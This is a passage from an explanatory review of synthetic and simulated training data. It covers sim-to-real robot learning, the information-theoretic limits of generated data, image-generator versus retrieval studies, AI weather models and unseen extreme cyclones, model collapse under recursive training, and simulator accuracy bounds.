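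In a smaller but fairer experiment, Liao and colleagues trained a standard trial-and-error method directly in the simulator, with the same movements, rewards and network sizes as SuperMimic. It reached 60% of the maximum reward after 18 hours on one processor and 72% on eight, while SuperMimic reached 82% in 1.2 hours on one processor. The policy from the main experiment also worked on a real robot, which performed a side roll and two kinds of flip.

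The world model was trained only on data from the simulator, so it has the simulator's errors as well as its own. Fresh simulator data helps correct the model's own errors but not the simulator's. The training also covered only flat ground, with no objects to handle. It left out the sudden pushes that developers often use to make a policy robust, because the model can't represent such abrupt changes. A developer who needs other terrain, objects or pushes has to put them in the simulator and find a model that can learn them.

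In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) deal with the inherited errors by refitting part of their world model on a real robot. The model has separate parts for interpreting sensor data, predicting movement and judging progress towards the goal. They train all three in simulation, then refit only the part that predicts movement, using 15 to 30 minutes of real data. On a slope covered in Teflon, the original model predicted that a four-legged robot's feet would hold. After refitting, it correctly predicted that they would slip, and its average prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

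The simulator helped here partly by supplying examples of failure, which are expensive to record on real robots. Levy and colleagues deliberately mixed poor and random actions into the simulated data. When they used the same amount of data from skilled behaviour alone, the success rate for inserting a peg in simulated tests fell from 90% to 10%.

The method assumes that the parts it keeps fixed remain correct in the real world. This is reasonable for a peg and a hole, because moving the peg closer to the hole is progress on any surface. But if the real camera shows something the simulator never rendered, such as a reflection that hides the hole, the part that interprets images may be wrong, and refitting the prediction of movement will not correct that error.

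## Whether generated data can add information

Supporters of real data and supporters of generated data disagree first about whether a generator can add information to the data it started from. A theorem called the data-processing inequality supports Levine's claim that invented experience teaches nothing new. But the theorem applies only when the real sample is the generator's sole source of information about the world, and in practice there are usually others.

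### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X; D), is the average amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Here X is an unknown fact about the world, D is a sample of real data, and Z is data generated from that sample. Suppose the world determines the sample, apart from chance, and Z depends only on the sample and on random numbers unrelated to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

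In words, the generated data contains no more information about the world than the sample did.

A bent coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Learning which side it is would give one bit of information, and a single flip gives 0.28 bits. If a program stores the result of that flip and generates new results that each match it 90% of the time, one generated result gives 0.17 bits. A thousand generated results reveal the stored flip almost with certainty, so together they give nearly 0.28 bits, but no number of them can give more than the flip itself. A second real flip would raise the total to 0.46 bits.

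Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together hold about X splits in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has D. It is zero because Z depends on X only through D. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

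Neither randomness in the generator nor repetition changes the result. A model that learns only from its own output can therefore at best keep the information it already has, which is one way to explain model collapse.

### What else can enter

The proof fails if Z also depends on the world through something other than the sample. If S stands for that other source, the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

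Generated data can therefore contain more information than the sample, by up to the amount S adds. Li and colleagues call a training process "information-open" when that amount is above zero.

S is often other data. When Azizi and colleagues used Imagen to generate images for ImageNet, S was the captioned pictures that Imagen had already been trained on.

In a simulator, S is the author's knowledge, such as the formula in the thrown-ball example. The inequality still applies, but it now limits the output to the information that the author and the measurements supply together. If the author guessed a friction coefficient, a million simulated grasps contain no more information about the true coefficient than the guess does.

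A filter can also add information to generated data. For example, a language model may propose a hundred answers to a programming problem, and a set of tests may keep the four that work. The answers vary because the model samples them at random, but the information about which ones are right comes from the tests. A filter fitted to the same sample D as the generator adds no information, because it only processes D in another way.

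The filter also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a language model that judged whether answers followed a user's instructions, using criteria it inferred itself. They repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments, keeping the answers it judged consistently. It accepted fewer answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms looked plausible throughout, so nobody could have detected the drift without an outside standard.

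### Learners with limited computing power

The theorem implies that AlphaZero's network contains no information about chess that isn't already in the rules. Self-play was still useful because no real player has enough computing power to work out the best move from the rules alone.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this limit into account. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed computing budget can extract from data, excluding the part that looks random to it. A rough estimate is the area between the learner's error curve during training and the curve's final level. This area is small for data that is trivial to predict, because the error drops at once, and for pure noise, because the error never drops.

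One test of the idea used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change at each step by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the outcome was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation. The three generating programs are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that the models could learn.

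A high score on this measure doesn't make data useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues note that it measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether the task needs that structure. Their work still explains why the objection that generated data adds no information is weaker than it sounds. Generated data can help a limited learner by supplying consequences the learner could not work out itself, or by concentrating on the part of a large dataset that it most needs to practise.

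### Scaling up generated images

Image classifiers allow a direct test because developers can generate as many pictures as they like. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on pictures from three text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse. Unlike Azizi and colleagues, they did not fine-tune the generators on ImageNet. They tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance weight, then increased the number of pictures for the best combinations.

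Up to about 4 million pictures, the error on real photographs followed a power law,

L ∝ (1/D)ᵏ,

where L is the classifier's loss, D the number of training pictures and k the rate of improvement. If k were 0.5, for example, four times as many pictures would halve the loss. Real photographs had a higher k than any of the generated sets. Beyond 4 million pictures the gains shrank, which the researchers attribute partly to the size of the classifier, since a larger one continued to improve for longer.

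The table gives accuracy on two sets of real test images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs much like the original ones, while ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. All the generated pictures come from Stable Diffusion.

| Training pictures | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million real | 66.7% | 40.3% |
| 1.3 million real (the full set) | 68.8% | 42.2% |
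| 1 million generated from captions of ImageNet photographs | 45.3% | 35.7% |
| 64 million generated from the same captions | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| 1 million generated from 80 general templates | 40.4% | 52.9% |
| 64 million generated from the same templates | 49.6% | 69.3% |

Models trained on 64 million generated pictures did far worse on ordinary photographs than models trained on 1 million real ones. On renditions, such as drawings, sculptures and origami, models trained on only 1 million pictures generated from the templates did better than models trained on the full real set. The templates include requests for such images, and Stable Diffusion had learned what they look like from its own training data. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so the generator added information that the real training set lacked.

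The prompts also added information. The best results on ordinary photographs came from captions that another model had written for ImageNet's real training pictures, so the generated set depended on the real one. Models trained on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion pictures reached 55.0% accuracy on ImageNet's standard test when the prompts were these captions, and 47.8% when they were class names alone. With class names, raising the guidance weight from 2 to 7.5 cut accuracy to 31.2%. The generator was the same each time, so what it had learned only partly determines how useful its pictures are.

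Classifiers trained on generated pictures did badly on some classes, such as tiger cats and vine snakes, because the pictures often showed the wrong thing. For a few classes, including bighorn sheep, generated pictures worked better than real ones.

Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They kept the captions fixed and paired them with real pictures, generated pictures, or a random choice of the two. Each model's score is its average accuracy on 15 classification tasks.

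| Captions | Generated pictures | Real pictures | Either, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

The mixture helped most when real pictures were scarce. But Stable Diffusion had learned from about 2 billion captioned pictures, so the first row compares a million real pictures with the same million plus information drawn indirectly from a much larger real dataset.

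### Retrieving real pictures instead

If the benefit comes from the generator's training data, a developer might do better to use that data directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the public collection it was trained on. For each of five recognition tasks, they built two extra training sets. They generated one by prompting Stable Diffusion with captions about the task's classes, and retrieved the other by searching LAION-2B for pictures whose captions named a class or whose content resembled it. They applied the same automatic filter to both, keeping the 30% of pictures that best matched their labels, and used each set to train an existing CLIP model further.

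The largest difference was in recognizing types of aircraft:

| Extra training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Generated data raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, but reaching 72% took about 33 times as many generated pictures as retrieved photographs. Across the five tasks, retrieved pictures always did at least as well as the same number of generated ones. Adding generated aircraft pictures to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy, so they didn't supply useful information that the retrieved pictures lacked.

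Part of the problem was that the generated pictures got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had some other arrangement. Geng and colleagues separated such errors from blurs and other traces of the generator by adding noise to the retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. This kept the same aircraft in each picture but added the generator's visual flaws. Any amount of this treatment reduced accuracy on aircraft, but heavily treated photographs still trained a better classifier than pictures generated from scratch, so both the visual flaws and the wrong details mattered.

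The result agrees with the data-processing inequality, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. The CLIP model had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved photographs weren't new to it either, yet they raised accuracy by almost 18 points. The gain came mostly from selecting relevant pictures and training on them again. A generator can also supply relevant pictures, but Stable Diffusion did so less accurately, which is unsurprising because a file of about 5 GB can't hold all the detail in tens of terabytes of pictures.

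Both studies used generators from 2022 and 2023, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The image studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier had mixed results. Better generators may well have corrected the A320's engines, but that wouldn't show that they beat retrieval. Comparing their output with a task's usual training set wouldn't show it either, because that comparison leaves out the photographs the generators were trained on.

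Retrieval also requires access to those photographs. Many companies keep their generators' training data private, and hospitals can't publish patients' scans. A generator may then be the only way to get at the information. Geng and colleagues mention an earlier medical study in which a classifier trained on images from a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to real medical images did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. The generator had learned from medical images that the retrieval method could not use.

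### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Retrieval can't help with an event that nobody has recorded. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

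A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens. The researchers made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data and trained five models from scratch on each. They tested all 25 models on the 20 strongest tropical cyclones of 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 5.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
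| Nothing | Followed the intensification fairly well, though too weakly |
| A random quarter, sparing the strong storms | About the same |
| Every moment with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5), also about a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

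The second row rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the third version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. It forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths as well as the other versions did, so the usual tests would not have exposed the problem.

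The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging. A model trained without strong storms from one ocean could use those from another, although it usually did less well than a model trained on the full record. Similar pressure alone wasn't enough, since the third training set still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics and they didn't help. Those storms get their energy differently and have a different relation between pressure and wind.

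The data-processing inequality doesn't forbid success here. Weak and strong cyclones obey the same equations, so a learner that inferred the equations from the weak ones could forecast the strong ones. FourCastNet apparently didn't learn physics in that way. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the surface, the inward pull of the pressure difference approximately balances two effects of the rotating wind:

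g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance, and the model trained on all the data was no more consistent with it than the one trained without strong storms. Its better forecasts evidently came from having strong storms in its training data.

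This matters for generated data because AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics simulators, so they are attractive for producing thousands of years of artificial weather. Sun and colleagues warn that such a dataset may hold no reliable information about storms beyond those in the short real record. It would contain many more storms, but the strongest might be no stronger than those the model learned from.

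### Later evidence on extremes

Other studies have found similar weaknesses in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths in 2020–2024 better overall than physics-based models but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. A 2026 study by Zhang, Fischer and others found that physics-based forecasts were better than AI forecasts for record-breaking weather.

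*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable reply. It examined 178 cyclones with newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, the AI model FGN forecast the storm's position better than the European weather centre's physics-based system. FGN also largely preserved the relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, against −0.88 in the reference data. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, still underestimated peak winds, and the physics-based system came closer.

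This weakens the general claim that AI models fail at extremes, but it doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment, because FGN's training data still included strong storms. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to other models that learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet on cyclones. Repeating the experiment with FGN would show whether better models need fewer examples of strong storms or can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data.

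### What a simulator can supply, and what it rests on

A physics simulator can produce a storm stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues consider physically based artificial storms a more promising addition to the training data than storms from a generative model. At the time, nobody had shown that a generative model could produce realistic extremes beyond its training examples. It is still difficult to place an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere without causing impossible weather around it.

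A simulator would take too long to produce a rare storm by chance. In rare-event sampling, researchers start many runs, periodically estimate which ones are heading towards an extreme event, drop the least promising and continue from slightly altered copies of the rest. By tracking what they dropped and copied, they can also work out how often the event would occur in an ordinary run. A fast AI model can make the estimates while the physics simulator produces the weather. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) explores this combination.

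In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a differentiable weather model to find small changes to the atmosphere that would have sent Hurricane Fiona of 2022 on a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest training data as one use for such storms. But this storm never happened, so nobody can check its strength against measurements, and confidence in that strength has to come from confidence in the model.

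That confidence has limits even for physics-based models. The equations of motion hold in any storm, but a weather simulator divides the atmosphere into cells and can't calculate what happens inside them. It approximates clouds, rain and friction at the sea surface with formulas whose constants researchers adjust to match observations. A formula that fits moderate winds may fail in extreme ones, as the fitted line did for fast throws.

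Coarse grid cells also cause errors. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, even though it is based on a physics model. On the grid used in these studies, neighbouring points are up to 28 km apart, which is too far to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still produce storms that are too weak. A simulator's extremes are most credible where known laws dominate, the cells are small enough, and the adjusted formulas have passed tests in the strongest conditions measured.

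### Experiments that would settle the point

The image studies show that a comparison can easily credit the generator with information that came from elsewhere. A fair test would give the models trained with generated data and those trained without it access to the same real data, including any used to train the generator or calibrate the simulator. Where the generator's training data is available, one group of models should train on the most relevant real examples retrieved from it. If generated examples still did better, the generator would have made the information easier to learn or combined it in a useful new way.

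A fair comparison also requires equal computation. Fan and colleagues trained for 95,000 steps on 1 million pictures and 285,000 steps on 4 million, so their larger datasets also came with longer training. The computation used to fit a generator and draw millions of samples could instead have gone to a larger classifier or to more training on the real pictures.

For rare events, researchers could extend the cyclone experiment by making three enlarged versions of the training set that lacks strong storms. They would add strong storms from a physics simulator to the first, add storms from a generative model fitted only to the reduced set to the second, and restore the same number of real strong storms to the third. They would then train a model on each version and test it on forecasting real Category 5 cyclones. If the simulated storms helped nearly as much as the real ones, the simulator's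 author would have supplied the missing knowledge. If the generative model's storms helped as well, the weak storms must already have contained enough information, which the forecasting model had failed to extract.

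## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on model output

When developers train a generative model on real data, a second model on the first one's output, and a third on the second's, each step can lose some of the information in the original data. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect training data from the web, which now includes generated text and images.

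### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose a developer measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, by maximum likelihood. The fitted mean is the sample average, x̄, and the fitted variance is

s² = (1/100) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This is slightly too small on average, because the measured heights lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is 99% of the true variance, σ². The developer now draws 100 new heights from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones and fits again. The variance loses another 1% on average, so after t generations its expected value is

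0.99ᵗ · σ²

After 100 generations, the average variance across runs is about 37% of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance pull up that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to correct the bias in the variance estimate. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its starting value, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance shrinks towards zero with probability one. The fitted mean also drifts, because each refit moves it at random and nothing returns it to its original value.

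### Why rare values go first

When a bell curve narrows, values far from its centre become disproportionately rare. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from the mean falls from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 1,060. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

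In categorical data, a rare value can vanish in a single step. Suppose a program generates 100 patient records at a time, drawing each diagnosis at random according to its frequency in the previous 100. A diagnosis with a frequency of 1% has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the next set, while one with a frequency of 50% is practically certain to appear. Once a diagnosis is missing, its frequency is zero, so it can't return in later sets.

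A larger dataset keeps more of the rare diagnoses, but a diagnosis that occurs only once still has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, whether the dataset holds a hundred records or a billion.

### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then fed it passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated each experiment five times.

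Each model's score was its perplexity on real articles, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It then rose by 20 to 28 points in the runs that kept no original articles. It rose only slightly in the runs that added a random 10% of the original data at each generation, although those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

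Most of the generated text became more predictable, but the later models also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which may have made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out unusual text even when the model has learned it.

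### Keeping the real data

In these experiments, most or all of the original data disappeared after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this procedure, called replacing, with accumulating, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything generated so far. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data was therefore itself synthetic, but it served as the standard for every later generation.

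The table gives the prediction error on original stories held back for testing. Lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, favouring probable words | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

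Replacing the earlier data made every model worse, and accumulating it made every model slightly better. The improvement may come from longer training, since the fourth model had four times as much text. But the amount of text doesn't explain why accumulation prevented collapse. When the researchers trained the first model in the table on an equally large dataset written entirely by its predecessor, its error still rose to 2.18. In the second row, favouring probable words made replacement far more damaging, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

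Accumulation worked less well for a simple generator of face images. The generator's error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### Why accumulation limits the damage

In the example of heights, suppose the developer keeps every sample and adds 100 generated heights each time. By the tenth generation, the new heights make up only a tenth of the 1,000 in the pool. Their random error moves the mean a tenth as far as it would if they were the whole dataset, and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The expected variance falls by 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. In generation t it falls by 1/t² percent, and these losses add up to a finite total. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, give the limit for n samples per generation as

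σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, the variance levels off at 98.4% of the original, whereas with replacement it goes to zero.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. If E is the error of the first model, which is fitted to real data, the error after n generations is:

- nE with replacement
- E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation, which never exceeds 1.65E

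After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. Neither method brings the error below E, however much data the models generate, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

Accumulation works only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can succeed under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines procedures that first select which variables to use. If this step drops a variable that matters, fitting the final model to accumulated data can't restore it.

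### The dispute over realism

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the replacement setting highly unrealistic because the data on the internet isn't deleted after a model is trained. They add that leading AI companies have already stored plenty of human-written text. Several of these researchers also worked on the accumulation studies, so they are defending their own earlier conclusion, but their argument is sound for models trained on the web.

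Replacement is more realistic where privacy rules prevent the original data from being shared. A hospital might release only synthetic patient records. If a second team fits a generator to those and publishes its own version, anyone who uses that version has data two generations removed from the real records and can't add the real records back.

Full accumulation isn't entirely realistic either, because it requires every model to train on a larger dataset than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of fixed size. The error usually levelled off, but at a higher value than with full accumulation.

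Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and others, for example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group counted this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

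*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one synthetic example per 1,000 can be enough to cause collapse. Definitions also explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and others. The paper uses "collapse" to mean that enlarging the training set no longer improves the model, and it counts any data that deviates systematically from reality as synthetic.

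The drag-free simulator of thrown balls, for example, gives distances that are 11% too long. If half the throws at each speed are simulated and half are real, a model fitted to them will predict distances 5.5% too long, however many throws there are. Its squared error will be a quarter of the simulator's. In general, if the synthetic share is p, the squared error that more data can't remove is about p² times the squared error from training on synthetic data alone. If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, that is a millionth of the synthetic-only error, which few developers would notice.

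Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take. In a model like the one with diagnoses, the expected number of generations until only one value remains is proportional to the dataset's size. They estimate that with web-scale data, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This estimate applies only to total collapse, and rare values can vanish in one generation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare data will be lost but consider it unclear how much.

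### When new real data keeps arriving

The web also keeps gaining human-made material, but nobody can reliably separate it from generated material. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies this case with a normal distribution. Each new batch mixes real and generated samples, and the developer adds it to the pool without knowing which samples are real.

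The fitted distribution provably approaches the true one as long as any fixed share of each batch is real, however small, but the speed depends heavily on that share. If less than half of each batch is generated, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. If 90% is generated, it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

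Turgeman and Tirer also repeatedly trained an image generator on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and its own output. Whenever some of the new data was real, later generations produced better images than the first, but they improved more slowly as the share of generated data grew. When that share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory for normal distributions doesn't predict.

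### Checking generated samples

If developers could identify the generated samples, they could leave them out. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, with a million samples in the pool and 90% to 95% of each batch generated, leaving them out would raise the effective number of real samples about a thousandfold. Developers who want to use generated data can instead check its quality and keep only the good samples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that training on large amounts of generated data requires this kind of verification.

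AlphaZero could train on its own games because the rules determined the result of each one. In most other fields, checking a model's output against an outside source takes a lot of effort. Amin (2025) reports in *Escaping Collapse* that concentrating a limited labelling effort on the hardest examples improves performance.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose having models verify their own output. This would take far fewer resources, but when Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on its own judgments, it ended up rejecting nearly every answer. Self-verification can remove obvious mistakes, but it can't restore a rare case that the model has lost.

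A filter can even speed up collapse if it removes unusual samples. Suppose the developer in the height example discards every generated value more than two standard deviations from the mean, because such values look suspicious. The filter removes fewer than 5% of the values but cuts the variance by about 23% in one generation, compared with the 1% lost through sampling. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) instead selects training images by entropy, a measure of variety, and reports improvements in both image quality and generalization.

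Developers can also edit real text instead of generating text from scratch. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues propose replacing only some of the tokens in real text, and prove that the error then stays bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion each generation, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 the number fell only slightly.

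### Whether simulators escape

A fixed simulator doesn't collapse, because nobody refits its rules to its own output, so its later datasets are as varied as its first. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the data comes from stable sources. A stable source can still be wrong, though, and the simulator that omits drag will repeat that error in every dataset it generates.

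A simulator can start to drift once developers recalibrate it on records that include its own output. Suppose a developer corrects the simulated throws with a factor that should be 0.9 but is currently 0.95, then recalibrates on a new archive in which 90% of the throws are simulated. The simulated throws match the current factor, so only the real ones correct it, and the recalibration removes just a tenth of the error. After ten such rounds, each with a new archive, about a third of the error remains. If all the throws were simulated, nothing would correct the factor, and random scatter in each archive would make it change at random from round to round.

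The developer may also re-estimate how much throws vary. If the archives contained only simulated throws, that estimate would shrink from round to round, like the variance of the heights. A robot trained on the later throws would then be poorly prepared for the variety of real ones. The damage is more limited than in a generative model, because recalibration changes only the fitted parameters. The simulated distance still grows with the square of the speed, however far those parameters drift.

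Comparing the simulator with the archive wouldn't expose the problem, since most of the records came from the simulator and would match it well. *Epistemology of synthetic data in Machine Learning* (Bouten, 2025) discusses this circularity in climate science, drawing on the philosopher Wendy Parker. Parker considers it most likely to cause trouble when researchers evaluate a simulation against a dataset that simulation results helped shape. Developers can avoid it by labelling simulated records when they create them and using only real measurements to calibrate and test the simulator.

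## How accurate a simulator must be: evidence from robotics

Even a simulator calibrated only on real measurements has some errors. Robots can tolerate a few of them, since ANYmal walked and Swift won races after training in imperfect simulators. The size of error they can tolerate depends on how long the task lasts, what the robot touches, and whether they also train on real data.

### How small errors build up

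The simulation lemma, a standard result about learning by trial and error, limits how much a policy's results can differ between a simulator and reality. Suppose a robot earns a reward r between 0 and 1 at each step. The policy's value is the expected total, in which a factor γ gives later rewards less weight:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

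The lemma measures the simulator's error by total variation, the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event at the next step. If a mug slips 30% of the time in the simulator and 31% of the time in reality, the total variation is at least 0.01. If it never exceeds ε, whatever the state and action, the policy's simulated and real values differ by at most

γε / (1 − γ)²

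The bound comes from comparing two runs of the policy from the same start, one in the simulator and one in reality. If their random outcomes are suitably paired, the runs separate with probability at most ε at each step. In the worst case, one run then receives the full reward at every later step and the other receives none. A separation at step t therefore makes their total discounted rewards differ by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by ε and summing over all steps gives the bound.

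The bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. It rises to 99 when ε = 0.01, which rules out almost nothing. The bound is γε/(1 − γ) as a share of the highest possible value, so a task that lasts ten times as long needs a simulator about ten times as accurate for the same guarantee.

Few robot simulators could meet this standard, because total variation ignores the size of an error. If a simulator always places the mug 0.1 mm from where it really lands, the simulated outcome never exactly matches the real one, so the total variation is 1, the worst possible value. Yet a robot with a camera would correct such a small error at the next step. Meeting the lemma's condition guarantees good results, but a simulator can fail it completely and still train a good robot.

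### Errors that more simulated data can't remove

A second result concerns the amount of data. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*, trained image-recognition networks on synthetic pictures and then fine-tuned them on real ones. The error on real pictures closely followed

error = A · n^(−α) + C

where n is the number of synthetic pictures, and A, α and C are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as n grows, but C stays the same.

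With the invented values A = 100, α = 0.5 and C = 8, the error is 9.0% at 10,000 pictures and 8.1% at a million. A hundred times as much simulated data lowers the error by only 0.9 percentage points, and adding more can't bring it below 8%. At that stage, a developer gains more by improving the simulator or collecting real data.

Robot policies show a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues, whose block-pushing policies stopped improving as the simulated data grew, also measured how quickly the average squared error in the policy's actions fell. They used a second, different simulator in place of the real world, and found that the error was roughly proportional to

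S^(−0.285) · R^(−0.587)

where S is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and R the number from the stand-in for reality. Doubling S cut the error by about 18%, and doubling R cut it by about 33%. This formula has no constant like C, but the measured error did seem to flatten at the largest values of S.

### Training on many inaccurate simulators

A developer who can't make one simulator accurate can train on many inaccurate ones, a method called domain randomization. For each run, the program draws the simulator's settings ξ, such as friction, lighting and camera position, from a distribution p(ξ). Training minimizes the policy's average error over all the draws. No single draw has to match reality, as long as reality falls within the range the draws cover.

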